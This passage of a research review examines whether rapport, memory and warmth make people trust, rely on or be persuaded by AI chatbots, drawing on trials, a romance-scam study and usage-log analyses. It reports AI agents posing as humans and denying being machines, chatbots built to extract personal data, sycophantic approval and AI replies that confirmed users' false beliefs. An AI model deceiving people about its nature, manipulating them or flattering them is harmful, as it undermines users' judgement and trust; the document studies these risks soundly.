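| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | Attachment (separation distress) | +6.0 |
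| Seeing it as a friend and not a tool | View of the relationship | +14.5 |

A relationship-seeking manner clearly changed how people saw the relationship and how close they felt. The measure closest to trust is comfort in sharing personal thoughts, since confiding in a company's chatbot makes people vulnerable. It rose by only 2.5 points. People were already fairly comfortable, averaging 68 across all the models, so they needed little encouragement to confide.

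The topic affected reliance about three times as much as the manner did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of this gap follows from the question, since someone who talks about her insomnia may get advice she can use that night, while someone who debates rail ownership probably won't. But people who discussed personal matters also rated their conversations 4.3 points less helpful than the policy group rated theirs, which is odd if the personal group relied on the AI because its advice was good.

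Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the models could change people's moral judgements or persuade them to give money to charity, but they plan to report those results in another paper. The published results therefore show how a relationship-seeking manner affects people's feelings and reported habits, but give only weak evidence of how it affects their decisions.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking an experience, which is the pleasure people get from it, and wanting it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but they can separate, as when a smoker craves a cigarette he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues suspected that liking and wanting might also separate in people who use relationship-seeking AI.

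While engagement with the relationship-seeking models fell, separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points per week across all the models, and somewhat faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Perceived understanding fell by an average of 1.7 points per week, again faster for the relationship-seeking models. On average, people seem to have become more reluctant to part from the AI while feeling less understood by it.

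However, most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week. The question was how sad people were that the week's conversations had finished, and in the fourth week they were losing the AI altogether. People may be sad to finish anything they have done every day for a month, even if they didn't enjoy it, so this rise isn't good evidence of a craving that builds up week by week.

The researchers also classified participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23 per cent, liking fell and wanting rose. The relationship-seeking models produced one extra case for every 23 people, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When the conversations were also about personal matters, there was one extra case for every 11 people. Even tiny changes were enough to put someone in this group. Because wanting rose for the average person, mainly in that final week, the method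 would count many people as wanting the AI more. The comparison between models is more reliable than the 23 per cent figure because the final week was the same for everyone.

At the end, people could leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent said goodbye. The relationship-seeking models didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests a rate of very roughly 28 per cent after one session. But the researchers didn't assign people at random to the month or the single session, and people who sign up for 20 conversations may well be more interested in talking to machines.

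There is better evidence that repeated contact affects people's plans to seek companionship from AI. After a month, those who had used a relationship-seeking model said they were 5.8 points more likely to do so in future. Among people who had only a single session, the same randomised comparison showed no significant difference a month later (1.3 points). The increase doesn't seem to have come from any improvement in people's lives, since the relationship-seeking manner had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing.

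### When the AI remembers

The trial by Kirk and colleagues bears on whether a shared history builds trust, because half the participants talked to a model that received summaries of all their earlier conversations. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember, these participants gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, against 33 for the others. Memory made no significant difference to how engaging or helpful participants found the model, and its effects on attachment were mostly null. Participants whose model had a memory saw it as slightly more of a friend (3 points) and were slightly more inclined to think that AI seems conscious (4.5 points).

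*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial designed mainly to test this kind of personal knowledge. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an AI for advice on their relationships. One group's AI had summaries of the previous days' conversations. Another group's AI had, from the first session, a profile based on a long questionnaire about the user's life and personality. A third group's AI started each session with no information about the user.

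In all the groups, closeness to the AI rose by about 0.15 points per session. Averaged over the sessions, it was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with a profile and 4.16 with neither. People in all the groups also thought the AI became more competent and more useful as the days passed. At the first session, people with either personalised AI were less inclined to take its advice than those whose AI had no information about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that early familiarity can seem presumptuous. But the memory group's AI had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, only instructions to personalise its replies, so people must have been reacting to its manner.

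Memory may have affected behaviour a little. According to an automated count of the messages, people's disclosures increased faster when the AI had a memory, although the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. In a task after the last session, this group accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions but no more of its impossible ones. Both results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests, so they could easily be due to chance.

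These two large trials are fairly good evidence that adding memory to a chatbot doesn't make people feel much closer to it within a month. They are weaker evidence about shared history, because users whose chatbot had no memory still remembered their conversations with it. The researchers varied only whether the chatbot could refer to those conversations. A warm manner could also partly hide the lack of memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking one thought it much more personalised (by 13 points) than those with a relationship-avoiding one did.

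Remembering also took the AI no effort, and neither trial gave it a chance to let anyone down, so its memory was poor evidence of goodwill. If people base trust on evidence, we would expect memory alone to have little effect. The null result fits that view better than the idea that feeling known is enough to create trust.

It is also hard to say why closeness rose over the five days. Everyone had the same number of sessions, so the cause could be familiarity, a run of advice that seemed good, or the topics, which changed each day. In the four-week trial, people felt less understood as time went on, but Kirk and colleagues first asked about this on the Friday of the first week, after five conversations, which is when the Google DeepMind trial ended. So closeness may rise for a few days and then slowly fade, although the two trials differed in their models, topics and questions.

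### Trust and emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that included a trust questionnaire. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a warmer and more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

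People who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it: they felt they needed it and were distressed without it. But the researchers asked about trust only once, at the end, and did not vary it. Trust may have made people dependent, or dependent people may have persuaded themselves that the chatbot deserved their trust. Or its advice may have happened to suit some people, who then both trusted it and became dependent on it.

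The randomised comparisons don't suggest that a more human design simply increases dependence. For the same amount of daily use, people with the expressive voice were slightly less dependent than people who typed (by 0.11 points on a five-point scale). Holding use constant may leave out part of the effect, however, because the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), and people who talked for longer were more dependent. The voice could therefore increase dependence by lengthening conversations, but the trial can't show whether longer conversations cause dependence, because people chose how long to talk.

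Personal topics produced slightly less dependence than a free choice of topic, whereas in the trial by Kirk and colleagues they produced more reliance than policy debates. The two results are compatible. People who choose their topic may pick whatever they most want the chatbot for, which would give them more reason to miss it than a set question about gratitude does. Acting on a chatbot's advice is also different from being distressed without it.

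No randomised trial longer than four weeks seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed people through ten daily sessions and asked them each time about familiarity, memory and willingness to confide, but it had only 24 participants, all students. Even the month-long trials involved little contact. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total.

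## Experiments on whether trust and rapport change what people do

Trust and reliance can come apart in either direction, so experiments on influence have to record people's decisions as well as their ratings.

### Trust without action, and action without trust

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ran an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how they would split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT, some with one of the human advisers, and the rest decided alone. The researchers truthfully told those who had an adviser whether it was ChatGPT or a person.

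People rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and also more rational and more convincing. Yet those who had talked to the AI planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those with a human adviser and £30.40 for those with no adviser. The differences in planned giving could be due to chance.

People may trust an adviser without being influenced by it, but in this experiment greater trust could hardly have changed the donations. When advisers named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. Suppose someone plans to give £28 and her adviser suggests £36. If she moves halfway towards the suggestion when she trusts the adviser, and a quarter of the way when she doesn't, she gives £32 with trust and £30 without it. An experiment of this size would probably miss a £2 difference. The AI also gave people less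 reason to change their plans, because it approved of the plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers.

The AI could have pushed people to give more. When the researchers had the model make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested sums much closer to what people had in mind.

Small changes to an AI's advice may not much affect how far people rely on it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio with advice from an AI. None of the variations tested, including an AI-written rationale, significantly changed how closely people followed the AI's recommendation. Their final choice depended mostly on how close they had been to the recommendation before seeing it.

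People sometimes act on advice they distrust. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes people who used a chatbot for cybersecurity tasks and received some bad advice, such as to disable a screen lock. Five participants who had little trust in the chatbot refused to follow the advice. Four others rated their trust very low but completed the task anyway, so an experimenter who looked only at their actions would have concluded that they trusted the chatbot. In all, participants finished 16 of 30 tasks, or thought they had, by following incorrect advice. Some hadn't noticed anything was wrong, while others didn't understand the topic and deferred to what sounded like an expert.

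### A week of messages from a hidden AI

Romance-baiting fraudsters befriend or court strangers online for weeks and then talk them into fake investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside such operations in Southeast Asia. Many of them were trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of staff contacted strangers and built their trust, and senior staff then took over to extract the money.

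All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using AI in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a system that built trust without human operators. Insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

The way these gangs divide their labour is some evidence that rapport helps them make money, because they have a strong incentive to find out what works. But it isn't a controlled comparison. The gangs drop people who reply rarely or seem sceptical, so those who reach the final stage are already the most willing. The gangs evidently don't think affection is enough by itself, since they also show victims small early profits before pressing for larger sums. The patient but selfish trustee in the repeated trust game similarly behaves well until the stake is high.

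Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build trust with people. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, exchanged text messages with two strangers for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both strangers were people, but one was an AI agent built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both partners had a real or invented life to talk about and followed similar plans for friendly conversation, which they kept platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

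The volunteers reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human (p = 0.004) and felt more connected to it (p = 0.020). They also rated it somewhat more reliable, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Forty-six per cent of them installed the AI's app, compared with 18 per cent for the human's.

In a group of 22, those percentages are ten people and four. The probability of getting such a gap by chance depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people installed only the AI's and none installed only the human's. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If nobody installed both, the split was ten to four, and the figure is 18 per cent. The paper calls the difference significant, but in either case it would have disappeared if a few people had chosen differently.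 Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out before the end.

The AI and the human also made different requests. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people who want to be better organised have no interest in puzzles.

The human partners were also beginners with six hours of training. They sent their messages as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas real fraudsters have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, so they had much more contact with it than with the human partners by the time it made its request. Keeping people talking may itself be a strength of the AI, but we can't tell from the trial whether its request would have worked better than a human's after equal contact.

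The main limitation of this result is that the AI concealed its identity, and the trial included no group that knew they were talking to an AI. When a few volunteers grew suspicious and asked, the AI denied being a machine. One volunteer said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". This volunteer had trusted a fictional lonely software developer, and might have felt quite differently about a chatbot.

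The experiment also had no group that received the request without first having a week of conversation. Gressel and colleagues compared two partners who had both tried to build rapport, and the one who earned more trust also got more people to comply. The volunteers who trusted the AI most may have been the ones who installed its app, but comparing averages can't show whether they were.

### AI against expert persuaders

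*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human.

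The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
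| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters study their old conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. The lead of 4.1 points comes only from the experiment they returned for. The lead before coaching, calculated the same way, was 6.0 points. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

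The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage in text, where they couldn't use their voices or faces, and £1 isn't much to give up. But the money was real, and random assignment makes the difference good evidence of influence.

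Maier and colleagues also had people discuss a donation with a recent language model, but donations didn't rise. The simplest explanation is that Hackenburg and colleagues told their model to raise money, while Maier and colleagues told theirs only to discuss the decision. The experiments also differed in the money at stake, which was a £1 bonus in one and £97 that people were unlikely to receive in the other, and only Maier's participants knew they were talking to an AI. Still, people rated the AI highly in both experiments but gave more only when it had been told to raise money.

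### Information or rapport

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. In the second, the researchers therefore limited some of the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. With these limits, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

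With shorter messages, the AI mostly had less room for facts, and the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI. If the AI had won people over with charm, one might expect it to keep some of its lead, since a short message can still be kind.

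That 89 per cent describes group averages, and individuals vary much more. The researchers also didn't assign a number of claims to each conversation, so groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of 77,000 people led by Hackenburg, provides similar evidence. It randomly assigned the instructions that told the models how to persuade, then compared how many claims each instruction produced with how persuasive it was. Akbulut and colleagues summarise that study as finding that tailoring arguments to people's backgrounds or existing opinions had a small effect compared with changing the model, its training or its instructions.

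The human persuaders' reports of their own tactics also suggest that rapport didn't make them more persuasive. For 71 per cent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those based on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own tactics and may have turned to stories when facts weren't working. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

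"Information" here includes inaccurate claims, which were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05). Some may have been impressed by the number of arguments without weighing each one. If so, the AI gained a kind of cognitive trust by appearing to know a great deal, and the result would count against the importance of warmth but not that of trust.

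The experiments may not settle the matter, even for warmth. The researchers told the AI to persuade people with information because that instruction had worked best in the earlier study, so it is unsurprising that the AI succeeded that way. An AI told to make friends first might have been less persuasive in 14 minutes but more persuasive after a month.

The limits on length and speed reduced rapport as well as information. People rated the limited AI's arguments 11.8 points weaker on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned 11.8 points less. They also felt 6.8 points less understood and enjoyed the conversation 6.4 points less. A long reply has room to respond to what someone said, and a partner who takes a minute and a half to answer can seem bored. The loss of information was the larger change, but the loss of rapport could explain some of the lost persuasion.

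The ratings can't separate the two, because people who have been persuaded may think better of everything about their partner. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them, and also found it more empathetic.

Everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion happens between people who already know each other, and that messages from friends can be unusually effective. Their results show that an AI can be more persuasive than a debater the listener has never met, but not whether it could be more persuasive than a friend or relative.

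The AI's effect also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Evidently, one conversation with a stranger doesn't give an AI much lasting influence, even when its arguments are good.

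### Getting people to reveal things

An AI might also use social skill to obtain information. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen described games of deception with 16,000 people. The players had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. Gausen called the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets from them, but gave no success rates and didn't say which people the systems had outperformed.

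If the players had to guess whether their partner was a human or an AI, an AI could have succeeded by passing for a human, by building rapport or by asking clever questions. A player who gave away a secret to an AI she mistook for a human might have kept it from one that she liked but knew was an AI. So the result may be alarming for security but only weak evidence about trust in machines.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) compares ways of getting people to disclose details such as their name, age and job. Chatbots with a reciprocal, social style obtained significantly more personal data than ordinary chatbots. Two other data-seeking styles appeared to collect even more, but people found them much riskier and probably gave some false or incomplete answers. People reported giving no more false data to the social chatbots than to the ordinary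 ones.

People behaved differently with the reciprocal chatbots than with the ordinary ones, but it isn't clear that rapport was the reason, because the reciprocal chatbots, unlike the ordinary ones, were also instructed to collect data. A better comparison, with the other data-seeking chatbots, suggests that the social style made people less wary but didn't make them disclose more.

A larger language model obtained significantly more data than smaller ones did, but people's opinions of the chatbots were almost the same. A more capable model may therefore gain influence without becoming more trusted.

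### Following an AI's personal advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied whether people act on a chatbot's advice in their own lives. The researchers, mostly from the AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers told all participants that the advice came from an AI and to treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice.

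This is strong evidence that people don't reject advice merely because a machine gave it. But 59.5 per cent of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, so a personal conversation raised the figure by about 16 points. That difference is hard to interpret because the groups received different advice, and it may be easier to take a daily walk than to take up pottery. The figures are also all self-reported, and people who have been asked twice about their life plans may not like to admit that they did nothing.

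In Mayer and colleagues' model, people act on trust only when it exceeds the risk they see, so they should follow advice less often when more is at stake. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear sign of this. More than 60 per cent of people reported following advice even when an automated rating put its stakes at "high" or "very high". They may have trusted the AI a great deal or not noticed the risk. The advice may also have deserved their trust, because the researchers filtered out harmful replies before anyone saw them, and had to remove fewer than one in a thousand.

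The trial varied one thing that resembles a social cue: whether the model had people's background details and their answers to questions about the problem. People followed its advice slightly more often when it had this information (77.7 per cent against 73.6). This could be because advice feels more caring when it comes from someone who knows you, or because knowing someone helps an adviser give more suitable advice, such as not suggesting a gym to someone who can't afford one. Luettgau and colleagues favour the second explanation. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people were at first less receptive to personalised advice, which fits the idea that people value better advice more than the feeling of being known.

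Sycophancy overall had no clear connection with following advice. When the researchers later divided it into parts, they found that people whose conversations contained more flattery had followed more of the advice. Flattery could have caused this, but the analysis was unplanned, and people who invite compliments may also be more inclined to follow advice.

### Does an AI label reduce persuasion?

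*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether people are harder to persuade when they know a message came from an AI, as they should be if an AI persuades by seeming like a friend. People read policy messages with a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this, how accurate the messages seemed or whether people would share them.

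The wider evidence is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes studies in which people who knew an AI had written a message thought less of it or its source. In one, people rated arguments with an AI label as less persuasive. In another, the label made the source seem less competent but didn't change whether people intended to use the advice.

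Much of this conflict may come from differences in what the researchers measured. Labeling an argument as AI-written seems to affect people's opinions of the source more than their opinions on the subject. Someone can call an argument unconvincing because a machine wrote it and still end up closer to its conclusion.

Evidence on behaviour is also mixed. Maier and colleagues cite one experiment in which advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. In another they cite, people playing economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after human advice than after AI advice.

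Labels don't weaken policy arguments, but they might weaken requests that rely on closeness, such as an AI's plea that a refusal would hurt it. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, labels lowered people's sense of closeness. Experiments with written messages can't show whether labels also weaken such requests, because readers have no relationship with the writer.

People also have to know when to expect a label. The UK AI Security Institute warns that people who are unsure whether their partner is an AI may trust its advice too much or share sensitive information more freely. Asking the partner whether it is an AI doesn't protect people if it has been set up to deceive them. Gressel and colleagues instructed three leading models to pose as human, then asked them five questions about whether they were an AI, 20 times each. The models denied it every time.

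### Rapport before a request

The most direct test of social influence would randomly assign some people to build rapport with an AI and others to spend the same time with it on something neutral. The AI would then make the same request of everyone and give the same reasons. If the first group complied more often, the rapport would be the cause. Telling half of each group that their partner was an AI would show whether rapport still has an effect when people know this. No published experiment seems to have used this whole design.

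Some experiments come close to testing whether rapport changes what people do. The friendlier chatbots that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested won no more money in the trust game, but people had chatted with them for only a few minutes, and the chatbots never asked for the money. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a robot either made small talk while it worked with people or kept to the task. Small talk increased rapport, and all 29 people in the small-talk group joined in, some for more than a dozen turns. The researchers left for future work the question of whether rapport has practical effects, such as making people more tolerant of a robot's mistakes.

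The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues has most of what is needed to test whether rapport changes what people do. When its results on charitable giving appear, they should show whether a month of relationship-seeking makes an AI more persuasive to people who know it is an AI, though they may not separate the effect of warmth from that of sycophancy.

Even if experiments showed precisely that rapport adds nothing to the effect of a single conversation, it could still matter by making people talk to the AI more often. In all the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to sit through the conversation. Outside a study, people can close the window, and they are more likely to come back to a partner they like. If friendliness doubled the number of conversations someone had with an AI, the AI would have twice as many chances to persuade them, and could return to the subject before the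 last effect had faded. To measure this, an experiment would have to let people decide how often to talk.

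## Usage records and surveys

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how much to talk to an AI, and the companies that run chatbots have records of what they say. These logs can show how common a kind of conversation is and which things tend to occur together. Surveys add information missing from the logs, such as who the users are and what they think of the chatbot.

Neither usage records nor surveys can easily show causes. If people who confide in a chatbot every night also trust it a great deal, the confiding may have built the trust, the trust may have led to the confiding, or loneliness may have caused both. Usage records also don't measure trust, because they show that someone asked for advice but seldom whether that person believed it or acted on it.

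### How much of the talk is personal

Companies usually study logs by having a language model read and sort the conversations, so that no employee has to. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 per cent of use to more than 70 per cent. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of all conversations, and most of the growth in use outside work wasn't intimate.

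Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4 per cent, according to a summary from the United Nations University (UNU). In its own summary of the research, OpenAI also sorts the messages another way and puts 11 per cent under "Expressing", which usually means personal reflection, exploration and play. That is almost five times the 2.3 per cent total for the first two categories, because the researchers defined the categories differently.

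Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. After removing requests for stories and similar writing, the researchers classified 2.9 per cent of conversations as affective, meaning that they were prompted by an emotional or psychological need. In most of these, people wanted advice about other people, or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations, though long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship.

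A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that in about 6 per cent of conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The later study also counted questions about careers and money, so its figure doesn't mean that personal use had doubled. Only 12 per cent of these requests were about relationships, compared with 27 per cent about health and 26 per cent about work.

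| Records | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to July 2025 | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT, to July 2025 | Messages "expressing" something, including play | 11% |
| Claude, 2025 | Conversations prompted by an emotional or psychological need | 2.9% |
| Claude, 2025 | Conversations for companionship or role-play | under 0.5% |
| Claude, March and April 2026 | Conversations asking what to do in one's own life | about 6% |

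These figures don't apply to chatbots in general. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40 per cent of Claude conversations concerned software development, whereas UNU puts programming at 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, so people who want it presumably use other chatbots.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, compared text with voice in about 400,000 conversations. Most of the emotional cues measured, such as expressions of affection, were three to ten times as common when people spoke. People may choose voice when they feel like chatting, so voice itself isn't necessarily the cause.

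### A few people or many

A small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. Suppose 100 people each have 300 conversations with a chatbot in a year, and a third of them talk to it about their feelings once a fortnight. Those talks make up 2.9 per cent of the 30,000 conversations. About the same share could come from three people who talk about nothing but their feelings.

Phang and colleagues came closest to telling these cases apart because they could link conversations to users. They ran automated classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, requests for support, or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. They compared "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, with a random sample of people who used that mode. Every sign appeared more often in the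 power users' conversations, some more than twice as often.

Even among power users, most of the emotional talk came from a minority. The researchers ranked about 6,000 power users who had more than 80 per cent of their conversations in English by how often each cue appeared. Most cues appeared rarely or never for most people. They appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

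In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The newsletter Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, as ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Strong attachment therefore seems to be rare among users of general chatbots, even though the total number of cases is large.

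### Handing over judgement

Sharma and colleagues, half of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations in which people might be giving up their own judgement. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her partner is manipulative. The chatbot could distort her beliefs by saying he is without knowing the facts. It could distort her value judgements by telling her to put protecting herself above talking to him, when she would have put talking first. It could distort her actions by writing an angry message that she sends unchanged but wouldn't have written herself.

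A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did afterward. The researchers therefore rated each conversation's *potential* for distortion, from none to severe. They took 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, used a small model to discard the irrelevant ones, and used a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the rest. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the paper.

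| Potential for distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Of value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Of actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI, in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

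Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (below 1 per cent). In one group of conversations, people came back 50 to 100 times or more to ask what romantic message to send next, and Claude gave them the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait.

This is a strong form of reliance, and in most cases people invited it by asking what to say or whether they were in the wrong. They seldom objected to the answer. That suggests trust, but some may have accepted the answer only because they had no better idea of how to reply.

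Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time and didn't follow users, so they couldn't tell how many people these rates represent. If someone has ten conversations a week, each with a 1 in 1,300 chance of severe potential for false beliefs, she has about a one in three chance of at least one such conversation in a year. But if all such conversations come from people who have them half the time, only 1 user in 650 is affected.

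Rates this low are also sensitive to small errors. If the rating model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the reported severe cases of distorted belief would be mistakes. When the researchers checked the model against human raters, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human ones. This supports the general picture more than the count of severe cases, since a moderate case rated as severe would still be within one level. The first screening also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, which makes the estimates too low.

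### Attachment, authority and acting on advice

The researchers also rated four user characteristics that they expected to make distortion more likely. Two of these are close to trust. *Attachment* is a strong emotional bond with the AI, which resembles affective trust, and was severe in 1 in 1,200 conversations. *Authority projection* is treating the AI as a superior and placing its judgement above one's own, and was severe in 1 in 3,900. The other two were dependence on the AI, severe in 1 in 2,500, and vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis, severe in about 1 in 300.

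Some conversations contained signs that the distortion had really happened. A user might say that she had ended a relationship because of a conspiracy Claude had confirmed, or that she had sent a message Claude had written and regretted it. Signs of false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations and signs of regretted action in 0.018 per cent. These are roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, and 2 per cent of those with the same potential for distorted actions. The true shares are probably higher, because few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

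Among conversations with at least moderate potential, these signs were more common when each of the four features was more severe. Attachment and authority projection had the strongest associations. This is the best evidence in the logs, though not proof, that people who feel close to an AI, or look up to it, do more of what it suggests.

This is still weak evidence that the closeness causes the harm. The same model rated the user's attachment and the signs of harm from the same text, so a user who writes dramatically could score high on both. A long conversation also leaves more room for both declarations of love and reports of what happened next. Authority projection was hard to measure. In some of the conversations flagged for it, the *user* wanted to be called "Master", and severe cases were more common than moderate ones, which is odd for a severity scale.

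### What people thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs up more often than average.

People gave below-average ratings when there were signs that their actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. This is partly true by definition, because regret was one of the signs. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Evidently they didn't think their beliefs were false, so their ratings can't be used to detect the problem.

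This fits the experiments in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic models. It is less conclusive, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who bother to rate a conversation aren't typical. But it shows that the preference isn't confined to paid participants. A company that trained its models to earn thumbs up, without correcting for this preference, would probably get more of the same behaviour.

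### Asking the users

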